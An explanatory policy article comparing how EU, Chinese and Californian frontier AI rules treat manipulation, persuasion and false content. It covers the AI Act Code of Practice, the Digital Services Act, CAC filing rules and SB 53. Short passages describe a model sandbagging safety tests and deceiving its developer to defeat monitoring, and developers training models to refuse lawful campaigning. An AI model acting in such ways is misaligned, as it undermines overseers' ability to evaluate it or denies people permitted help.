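# Why Chinese, EU and Californian frontier AI rules count manipulation and information harms differently

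## The three sets of rules and what it means to count a harm

Frontier AI rules place duties on companies that build or offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under most of these rules, the duties depend on which large-scale harms lawmakers count. A developer must look for those harms, report what it finds and sometimes withhold a model, but it has no such duties for harms the lawmakers left out.

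The European Union, China and California treat AI's influence on what people believe differently. In the EU, companies that sign a voluntary code must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic, large-scale distortion of beliefs or behaviour, alongside the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In China, a regulator reviews a service because of its power to sway public opinion or move people to act together. California's statute, SB 53, covers mass death, serious injury and property loss, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not include influence over beliefs.

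### Legal status, scope and penalties

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | AI Act: binding law. Code of Practice: a voluntary way to comply | Binding administrative rules, chiefly the Interim Measures of 2023 | State statute, in force since January 2026 |
| Who falls under it | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 training operations, or of models that the Commission designates | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
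| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with other ministries | California Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No figure in the Interim Measures; other statutes apply | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The AI Act is an EU regulation that directly binds companies in every member state. Its *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to test those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 is short and general, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine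 months on the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is the relevant part here. Until European technical standards are ready, providers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign still have to deal with systemic risk and must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

The compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations used in training, decides which models carry these duties. The total is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in the class, and the Commission can add others by decision. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote in 2025 that they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.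 The threshold has not changed. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the main delays that the law firm A&O Shearman describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concern "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, as it does for the largest developers, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules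 applied to new models from August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, traces the layers of China's rules from recommendation algorithms in March 2022, through synthetic media later that year, to the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. The CAC, the main regulator of online content, issued the Interim Measures with six other government bodies, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use, and they have no compute threshold.

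China's maximum penalty is harder to state than the EU's or California's. The CAC's draft included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulators dropped it from the final text. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the measures still provide for penalties, and reads them together with the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. On that reading, the size of a fine would depend on which other law a provider had broken. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

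The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Its threshold for training compute is ten times the European one, and compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards it. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The act's civil penalty applies only to these larger developers, not to smaller ones that breach their duties.

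### What a developer owes when a harm counts

A company that has signed the EU Code has little discretion over how it handles the four risks that the drafters named. It must write scenarios of how each could come about, gather outside evidence, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also set measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decide with a safety margin whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It must report all this to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or shortly afterwards if the Office agrees to a delay.

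For other risks, signatories compile a list of candidates from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, then determine for themselves which ones are systemic. A company therefore cannot decide at the outset that a named risk does not deserve a full analysis.

The Californian duties are mainly about disclosure. A large developer must describe in its framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. It must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent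 danger of death or serious injury. The act gives state officials no power to refuse a release, but the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

Chinese providers need something closer to permission. A service that meets the public-opinion test must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Bit Wise found that this had grown into two procedures for generative AI. The older algorithm registration was largely a formality. The newer one, for public-facing products, required companies to give provincial officials test accounts before launch and could involve several rounds of retraining until the CAC was satisfied.

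Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as a registration requirement that many firms meet without a licence, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials ran it more like a licensing regime, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews with Chinese lawyers, from April to June 2024, fit Sheehan's account better, at least for chatbots open to the public. The lawyers warned that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, so the details may well be out of date. By August 2024 the CAC had announced 190 successful filings. It doesn't publish failures, and one lawyer doubted that a company could fail, because one that falls short adjusts its model and tries again.

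A harm that falls outside the frontier rules can still be illegal. In California, SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a company whose chatbot defrauds customers is still liable for fraud. In the EU, the Digital Services Act separately requires very large online platforms and search engines to address risks to elections and public debate from artificially generated content, according to Recital 120 of the AI Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In China, every provider covered by the Interim Measures is responsible as a producer of online content, whether or not its service requires a filing.

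Frontier rules require developers to do some work before anything has gone wrong, but under SB 53 that work need not include testing whether a model can shift the opinions of large numbers of people, publishing the result or informing the state. Laws against fraud or defamation mostly apply after someone has suffered a harm, and they usually need an identifiable victim. A small shift in the beliefs of a million people might lead to no lawsuit, and perhaps nobody would know they had grounds for one.

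### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and false content

Debates about AI and public opinion often confuse four things. The broadest is persuasion, which means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, honest or dishonest. For example, a chatbot persuades a hesitant parent if it changes the parent's mind by explaining accurate vaccine data.

Manipulation is harder to define. The EU Code names a risk after it but has no glossary entry for it, and does not define persuasion either. In ordinary use, the word suggests influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting a weakness. Suppose a companion chatbot learns that its user dreads being alone, and hints that it will be less available unless the user signs a petition. Most people would call this manipulation even if everything the chatbot said about the petition were accurate.

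The Code does define deception, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition includes behaviour aimed at escaping oversight, such as a model recognising a safety test and deliberately doing badly on it, which misleads the model's evaluators but doesn't change anyone's politics. California also counts some deception of this type. Under SB 53, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

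Whether content is false or illegal depends on what the model produces, regardless of its effect on anyone. If a model invents a criminal conviction in a biography, the content is false even if no reader believes it. A sexual image of a real person made without consent can be illegal even if it misleads nobody.

One act can fall into several of these categories at once. A cloned recording of a candidate's voice that tells supporters the election has moved to Thursday is false content that deceives people and changes what they do. It still matters to distinguish the categories, because a safeguard for one can miss another. A filter for false statements would miss the companion chatbot and its petition, and a test of persuasive power would miss the invented conviction.

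The EU rules keep some of these distinctions. The Act's explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, mentions harm to democratic processes, the spread of false or illegal content and the facilitation of disinformation among possible systemic risks. The Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks and includes persuasion and deception among its means. It includes false and illegal content only among the examples that a company considers when identifying further risks. The Chinese measures, on the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, address the manipulation of public opinion and the spread of sensitive or misleading information together.

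### Rules for models and rules for services

The three regimes are hard to compare directly because they regulate different things. EU and Californian lawmakers list risks of models, meaning the trained systems themselves, and identify those models mainly by capability, using training compute as a proxy. Chinese regulators supervise services, and the filing duty depends on a service's reach into public life, regardless of whether the underlying model is at the frontier.

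The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reach, and under the Code the number of a model's users is one possible source of such risk. But the definition also requires that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, so popularity alone should not bring an ordinary model under these rules.

Counting influence as a harm therefore means something looser in China than in the EU. A European signatory has to assess how much its model could distort what people believe, and whether that is acceptable. The Chinese test depends on what kind of service the provider offers. The CAC does not need evidence that the model is unusually persuasive, so a filing is weak evidence that Chinese officials regard AI persuasion as a danger on the scale of a biological weapon.

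The two approaches can also cover different companies. If a start-up adapts a small model, far below either compute threshold, and offers it to the Chinese public as a chatbot for discussing the news, it would probably need to complete the Chinese filing. If it offered the same product in the EU or California, it would ordinarily have no frontier duties, however many people used it. By contrast, if a large company trained a model above 10^26 operations in California and kept it for its own researchers, SB 53 would require a framework for managing the catastrophic risks of internal use. The Chinese measures would not apply to that model, because they exclude technology that provides no service to the public.

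## The European position: manipulation is a systemic risk of frontier models

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agrees to treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of its frontier models, even if it doubts the evidence. The definition is in Appendix 1.4, after the entries on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It determines which kinds of influence a company has to look for, but leaves much to the company's judgement.

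### What the definition covers

The core of the entry, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is a risk from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The word "enabling" means that the risk exists if a political consultant or a foreign intelligence service could use the model to manipulate people, even if the model would not do so on its own initiative. Another appendix lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of systemic risk, so a model that misled people without instructions would presumably count too.

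"Strategic" probably excludes more than any other word in the entry. The Code does not define it, but in ordinary use it implies a purpose. If a chatbot invents a closing time for polling stations and repeats it to thousands of voters, it gives them a false belief, but nobody is pursuing a goal. The same seems true when millions of people consult the same few models and their opinions gradually grow more alike. "Distortion" is less clear. It suggests that people end up with beliefs they would not have reached by their own judgement, but the Code gives no test for telling a distorted belief from one that has merely changed.

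The distortion must target either large populations, such as millions of voters in an election campaign, or "high-stakes decision-makers". The target can be a single decision-maker, such as a central banker about to set interest rates or a general deciding whether a missile warning is real. The entry therefore sets no minimum number of people influenced, although the impact of any systemic risk must be able to spread at scale.

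The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting (fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient). Any one of them is enough, and persuasion does not require false beliefs, so a campaign made up entirely of accurate statements could fall within the definition. The entry includes "significantly enhancing" these capabilities, which implies that a company should assess how much its model adds to what a campaign team could already do with ordinary software and staff.

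The drafters particularly stress multi-turn conversations and influence that people do not notice or could not reasonably detect. In a conversation, a model can respond to a person's doubts with a different argument, which a leaflet can't do. People who don't notice the influence have no reason to discount it or complain. The definition doesn't require either feature, so it doesn't exclude a single, openly labelled AI advertisement, though that is far from a central case.

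According to the entry's last sentence, such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including through exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. The risk counts even if a company has not found that anyone's vote changed.

### Why manipulation qualifies, and false content may not

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which sets three conditions for calling a risk systemic. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer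 to the companies that build products on the model. Appendix 1.2 of the Code's safety chapter repeats these conditions as "essential characteristics".

The Code does not work through how the four specified risks meet the conditions, so a reader has to reconstruct the reasoning about manipulation. The kind of influence that the drafters stressed is plausibly linked to advanced capabilities. To persuade a stranger over twenty messages, a model has to remember what the person said, infer what matters to them and answer unfamiliar objections, and a more capable model should do this better. It is easier to show that the risk can spread across the value chain. If a developer's model is good at exploiting loneliness, every company that builds a companion app on it can obtain the same ability.

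The AI Act probably applies a market condition even to harms to democracy because its legal basis is largely the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. The impact can come through effects on fundamental rights or society, so a distorted election would probably count even if it caused no financial loss.

Appendix 1.2 also lists characteristics that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but are not essential, and several fit manipulation well. A campaign in the last days before a vote can spread faster than any correction, a country cannot easily rerun an election, and a small group with many automated accounts could affect far more people than its size would suggest. The risk also grows with the number of users.

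The rules for false or hateful content are weaker than those for manipulation. Appendix 1.1 lists illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising and false content only as examples, along with risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression, so a company decides for itself whether each has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. It can easily conclude that false content doesn't, because a small, old model can also write a false news story. Even if the company does find the risk systemic, it can judge it by criteria other than capability levels if such levels are unsuitable, which it can't do for manipulation.

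The Code therefore mentions "democratic processes" twice, with different consequences. If a model could help a political party covertly persuade voters, the company must carry out the full assessment. If the same model could help a government identify and track protesters, the company would first decide for itself whether that risk was systemic, even though the threat to democracy might be just as serious.

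### From scenario to report

A developer about to release a new model in the EU already has manipulation on its list of risks, so it starts by writing scenarios. In one, a contractor for a political party might use the model to hold long private conversations with undecided voters, adapting each to what the voter reveals. In another, an assistant that a minister's staff use every day might slant its briefings. The Code does not set a number of scenarios, and their level of detail need only be appropriate.

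The developer then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model. It can review the research literature and past incidents, interview experts, or ask members of the public, including vulnerable groups, how models affect them. It must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include simulations, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

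The developer uses these results to model how a capability could lead to harm. It can express the estimated risk as a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros, or with a word such as "moderate". This flexibility matters here because there is no agreed way to put a price on a distorted election.

The developer must also set its own risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. A tier might, for instance, compare the model with a trained human canvasser. The Code doesn't supply tiers for manipulation, so two companies could set very different ones. Each must justify its choice and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far.

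If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it can filter requests and outputs, train the model to refuse some tasks, or limit access to vetted users. The safeguards have to suit the way the developer distributes the model and withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. Meeting these requirements is much harder for a developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, because it can no longer monitor users or cut off their access.

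The report to the AI Office must give the reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the evidence themselves. The developer generally has to send an update every six months for its most capable models. It publishes a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

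After release, the developer has to keep monitoring the model and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The developer must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Manipulation has no deadline of its own. The closest category is an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which the developer must report within 15 days. A covert campaign that changed many opinions without breaking such a law or seriously harming anyone's health or property might never trigger a report.

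No fine or formal decision about harmful manipulation appears to have been made public between August 2026, when enforcement began, and early October. A first case would more likely concern a company that failed to write scenarios or set tiers than one whose model manipulated the public. Officials can check for these in a company's report, but they would struggle to prove that a model had distorted anyone's beliefs.

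### How the wording narrowed

The Code's drafters started from Recital 110 of the AI Act, which lists disinformation and harm to democratic processes among many possible systemic risks. The Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to MLex's *Draft of EU General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice published by Commission* (2024). The draft had a single entry for large-scale "persuasion, manipulation or disinformation", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists the entry's examples as election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

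In the second draft, the chairs renamed the entry "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" and dropped disinformation from it. They also removed loss of trust in the media and homogenised knowledge. They tied the risk to high-impact capabilities and kept election interference as an example, along with coordinated campaigns that harmfully distort public discourse. The revised entry described a risk closer to a hostile campaign than to the general effects AI might have on public debate.

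The chairs also explained how they chose risks for the mandatory list. A risk had to be well recognised in international frameworks, companies had to be able to assess it at the level of the model, and existing work had to show that they could assess at least some aspects of it. The chairs accepted that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. This matters for manipulation, because much of the risk depends on who uses the model and how they reach people.

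The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It moved illegal discrimination, which had been on the mandatory list in the first two drafts, to the optional list, but kept manipulation mandatory. The final text of July 2025 contains the present definition, which no longer mentions election interference by name. The final text also drops "large-scale" from the entry's title, so the entry can also cover manipulation of an individual decision-maker and is, in this one respect, wider than the second draft's.

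It is hard to say who obtained which change. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, records 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. Where the chairs explained a revision in the second draft, they referred to "some respondents" without naming them. The published comments show more clearly whose requests were rejected. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, suggested in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that manipulation should move to the optional list, at least until the next review, but the drafters did not move it.

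The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, wanted a longer mandatory list. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the drafters had read "specific to high-impact capabilities" too strictly and so made discrimination and privacy risks optional. CDT quotes the drafters' answer that other laws could deal better with those risks. The same argument could apply to manipulation, which at least two other EU rules address.

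### The ban on manipulative systems and the Digital Services Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's explanatory text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers systems that have this effect as well as those whose makers intend it, and includes harm that builds up over time. The ban applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, whether or not they contain a frontier model.

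The other is Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the article's four categories of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce these risks.

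| | Harmful manipulation in the Code | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Digital Services Act, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Signatories with frontier models | Anyone who sells, supplies or uses a banned system | Very large platforms and search engines |
| When | Before release and afterwards | At any time; the system is illegal | In regular assessments of a running service |
| Kind of influence | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Distortion of behaviour that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Harm to civic discourse or elections, with or without AI |
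| What it catches that the others can miss | A dangerous capability that nobody has used yet | A small product that manipulates its users | The spread of content that people wrote by hand |

A start-up's companion app that pressures lonely customers into ruinous spending could break the ban even if it runs on a modest model and has only a few thousand users. The Code and Article 34 would not apply to it. If activists write false stories about a candidate by hand and a large social network's recommendation system spreads them, only the Digital Services Act applies. The Code matters most when a developer offers a persuasive model to other businesses and no one has yet built a manipulative product with it. The developer may not run a large platform, so neither of the other rules gives it a reason to test the model for manipulation.

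CDT makes a similar point about fundamental rights in general. Article 34 would bind a model's developer only if the developer also ran a very large platform or search engine that relies on the model. CDT also cites an early analysis of platforms' first risk reports, which found that the reports focused more on what users post than on how the services are designed. If this continues, a platform's own AI features could get little scrutiny even where the law covers them.

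All three rules share a gap. Suppose a company with a mid-sized model, well below the EU threshold, offers a chatbot that quietly favours one political party. The shift in opinion causes no significant harm to any particular person, and the chatbot isn't part of a very large platform. The ban would be difficult to apply, and the other two rules would not apply.

### The case for listing manipulation

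The developer is best placed to examine a model before its release. Unlike an election authority, it can test versions without safeguards, compare them with earlier models and delay the release. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares general-purpose models to engines. She argues that regulators set safety standards for a car engine instead of separately certifying each vehicle that contains it. Assessing a model once can help protect the users of thousands of products built on it.

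Listing manipulation as a systemic risk also prevents companies from deciding for themselves whether it is one. They have reasons to decide badly, because engaging, persuasive models are commercially attractive for uses such as sales and customer service, and a company that found manipulation wasn't systemic could avoid expensive human studies. Companies must also define risk tiers, which means writing down how much persuasive power would be too much before they know a new model's results. CDT, which disliked much of the third draft, praised this requirement and compared the unacceptable tier to a red line.

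The most general argument is precaution. In a recital of the safety chapter, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. They also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. The second draft cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the environment, for the precautionary principle. An environmental regulator can restrict a chemical before studies of it are complete, because the damage might be permanent by then.

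Under a precautionary approach, doubts about today's models do not rule out treating manipulation as a systemic risk. Researchers still disagree about how far persuasion in experiments carries over to elections, and if the effect turned out to be large, the public might learn of it only after a vote that no court would annul. A weakness of precaution is that it can justify listing almost any speculative harm. It is easier to defend here because the Code first requires companies to investigate, and a company that finds little danger can release its model.

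### Objections and replies

One objection critics make to the listing is that a model alone does not manipulate anyone. Someone has to build a product, find an audience and send it messages, and other people can increase or reduce the harm at each stage. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier scholars who made this objection to the AI Act's whole treatment of systemic risk. They also distinguish failures of a single model from those that arise when a company connects a model to a platform. Their example is Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. Hugging Face warned in its comments on the first draft that an approach that looks only at models and ignores context could handle risks inappropriately.

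The final Code partly meets this objection. Signatories must consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into, and the number of users counts as a source of risk. A developer that runs its own chatbot must also monitor the model there. But the tiers still have to rest on capabilities, which are a poor guide to harm when the harm depends mostly on distribution. A moderately persuasive model inside an app with 200 million users might shift more opinions than a highly persuasive one with a few thousand. The engine comparison has the same weakness, because road safety also depends on drivers and speed limits. This is a reason to keep the Digital Services Act alongside the Code, but not a reason to stop testing the model.

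The vagueness of the term is a more serious problem. Hugging Face complained that the third draft left developers to define both "harmful" and "manipulation", even though their commercial interests may conflict with public health. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* had found the same problem in the second draft, which would have given providers wide discretion to decide what counted as election manipulation. By contrast, a company assessing the risk of biological weapons can ask whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, and experts know what a pathogen is even if they disagree about the answer.

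The final definition is better than a bare reference to manipulation because it names targets and means, which gives a company somewhere to start. The AI Office can add guidance, and its taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. But the drafters left open the hardest question, which is where persuasion ends and distortion begins. Until someone answers it, a conscientious company may hold itself to a stricter standard than a careless one, and both could claim to follow the Code.

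Hacker and colleagues also ask why large-scale manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since many kinds of model can cause it. In March 2025, Hugging Face found no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance played a major role in misinformation on platforms. If that is right, manipulation fails the first condition of Article 3(65), and it is hard to see why it is on the list when discrimination was removed. CDT cites research in which larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of African-American English, so discrimination can also increase with scale.

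Defenders can reply that the entry covers something narrower than misinformation. Old models can fill a website with false stories, but holding a persuasive, individually tailored conversation with each of a million people requires a more capable model. Appendix 1.2 also allows for a risk that increases with capability, even if some of it exists at lower levels. This reply works for now, but the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, so an ability that is at the frontier now will become ordinary in a few years. The danger to voters would be no smaller, and probably greater, since many more companies would offer that ability. Yet the chairs have asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

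The last objection is that the rules could lead developers to restrict lawful speech. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. An environmental group might ask a model for fifty versions of a truthful letter against a new motorway, each written for a different kind of resident. This is persuasion with personalised targeting, but it is also ordinary campaigning. To keep its report to the AI Office simple, a developer could train its model to refuse such requests. The group would have no official decision to challenge, because a private company would have made the choice. Hacker and colleagues describe a related worry that the Digital Services Act's open-ended list of risks leaves room for political pressure on how platforms interpret it.

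The Code offers some protection against this. It contains no list of forbidden opinions, and the drafters committed to proportionality and to the Charter. Appendix 1.1 requires companies to consider risks to freedom of expression, so excessive refusals could themselves count as a harm. Companies must also tell the AI Office which topics their models should refuse, so officials could notice if political campaigning were among them.

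These protections are weaker than they could be. In the second draft, the chairs added a note to the discrimination entry clarifying that it did not cover the lawful exercise of free expression. They added no such note to the manipulation entry, where it was at least as necessary, and the final entry has none. Developers also have a stronger incentive to be too restrictive than too permissive. A developer that releases a dangerously persuasive model has to explain itself to the Commission and may face a fine, while one whose model refuses to help with a lawful petition mostly risks annoying its customers.

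## The Chinese position: influence over the public is the reason for oversight

Chinese regulators were examining online services for their influence over the public almost five years before they had rules for chatbots. The legal test is whether a service has "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity". The CAC first applied this test widely to forums, blogs and live streams, and later included it in the rules for AI. Unlike the EU's entry on harmful manipulation, the test doesn't require any distortion of beliefs or behaviour.

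### The test of 2018

The idea came from the regulation of news. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued rules for new technology in online news, the *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定* (2017). Under these rules, officials set the level of a security assessment partly by a technology's public-opinion attributes and capacity for social mobilisation. The CAC then applied the same test far beyond news, in provisions that took effect on 30 November 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the full text of those provisions in English.

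The first part of Article 2 lists functions such as forums, microblogs, chat rooms, group messaging, short videos and live streaming. The second covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or has "the capacity to incite the public to engage in specific activities". The Chinese verb translated here as "incite", *fadong*, is more neutral and closer to "mobilise". The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, translates the same clause without implying wrongdoing. The definition therefore covers a group chat whether neighbours use it to arrange snow clearing or to plan a protest.

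Article 3 sets out when a provider must carry out a security assessment:

- It launches a service with these attributes, or adds such functions to an existing one.
- It adopts new technology that greatly changes the service's public-opinion attributes or mobilising capacity.
- Its user base grows markedly, with the same result.
- Illegal or harmful information has spread, which suggests that its existing safeguards are inadequate.
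- Cyberspace officials or the police, at city level or above, demand an assessment in writing.

In the first two cases the provider must submit its report before the launch or change, and in the others it has 30 working days. It can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Officials then review the written report, and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. If a provider refuses to do an assessment, officials publish a notice that its service carries security risks.

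Most of what the provider has to assess concerns control over users. Article 5(5) includes "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", alongside the protection of personal data and the spread of harmful information. The provisions don't define this loss of control, but the rest of Article 5 suggests what it means. A provider must check its arrangements for verifying users' identities, logging when and from which network address they connect, and keeping records of what they post. It must also have ways to help cyberspace officials, the police and state-security bodies. If a call to gather in a city square spread through the service, the provider should be able to find out who started it and stop it.

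The EU Code also uses the phrase "losing control" as the name of another specified risk, where it means that people can no longer control an AI model. In the 2018 provisions, the danger is a crowd getting out of control, and the technology matters because it helps the crowd form.

### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

Four Chinese regulators extended the test to recommendation algorithms in March 2022. Under Article 24 of their rules (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022), a provider whose service meets the test must file details of its algorithm, including its type, its area of use and a self-assessment report, within 10 working days of starting the service. Officials then have 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a filing number. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. A provider that fails to file and refuses to correct this can be fined between 10,000 and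 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) if no other law sets the penalty.

The 2022 rules also made influence a matter of degree. Article 23 provides for grading services by their public-opinion attributes or mobilising capacity, type of content, number of users, the importance of their data and how much they interfere with what users do. A video app with 300 million users could therefore face closer supervision than a hobby forum, even though both meet the basic test.

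The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (AGORA, 2022), in force since January 2023, repeat the test for technology that generates or alters text, sound, images and video. Article 19 also requires filing by "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind someone else's service. Bit Wise explains that Baidu filed its ERNIE model both as the provider of a consumer app and as a technical supporter for business customers. Under Article 20, new products and functions that meet the test also need a security assessment. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) mention AI dubbing and virtual idols among the services these rules may cover.

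Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), reproduced by AGORA, extends the same assessment and filing duties to generative AI. The measures don't define the test again, so the nearest definition is still the one the CAC wrote for forums and live streams.

That definition fits chatbots awkwardly. A person who asks a chatbot about pensions is not voicing an opinion to the public, and the reply doesn't gather a crowd. One could still argue that a service answering political questions for millions of people shapes public opinion more directly than a forum does, or that it could write the posts that bring a crowd together. Regulators seem not to have needed that argument. Bit Wise found that they generally applied the fuller review to every generative AI product open to the public, and perhaps to some intended only for businesses,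 so in practice the test has become little more than whether the public can use the service.

### How filing works now

According to Bit Wise, the stricter of the two filing procedures requires a company with a new chatbot to prepare a large package of documents, including a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the CAC leaves pre-launch tests to outside agencies. No official account describes these tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the main concern was the content of the model's answers. Companies seem to stay in contact with the CAC after launch, much as social media platforms do.

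A company that builds an app by calling an already-filed model through a programming interface only has to register with the local branch of the CAC. It must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on the product page.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). National filings are growing quickly. There were 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 497 were added in the first ten months of 2026.

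ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures are not a count of Chinese AI models or companies. They also don't show how strict the process is, because they leave out failures. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed a filing. But 60 of those models came from academic institutions, some of which may never have intended to release them publicly.

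China has accepted more than a thousand filings, though, so its test covers far more than the handful of providers that the chairs of the EU Code had in mind.

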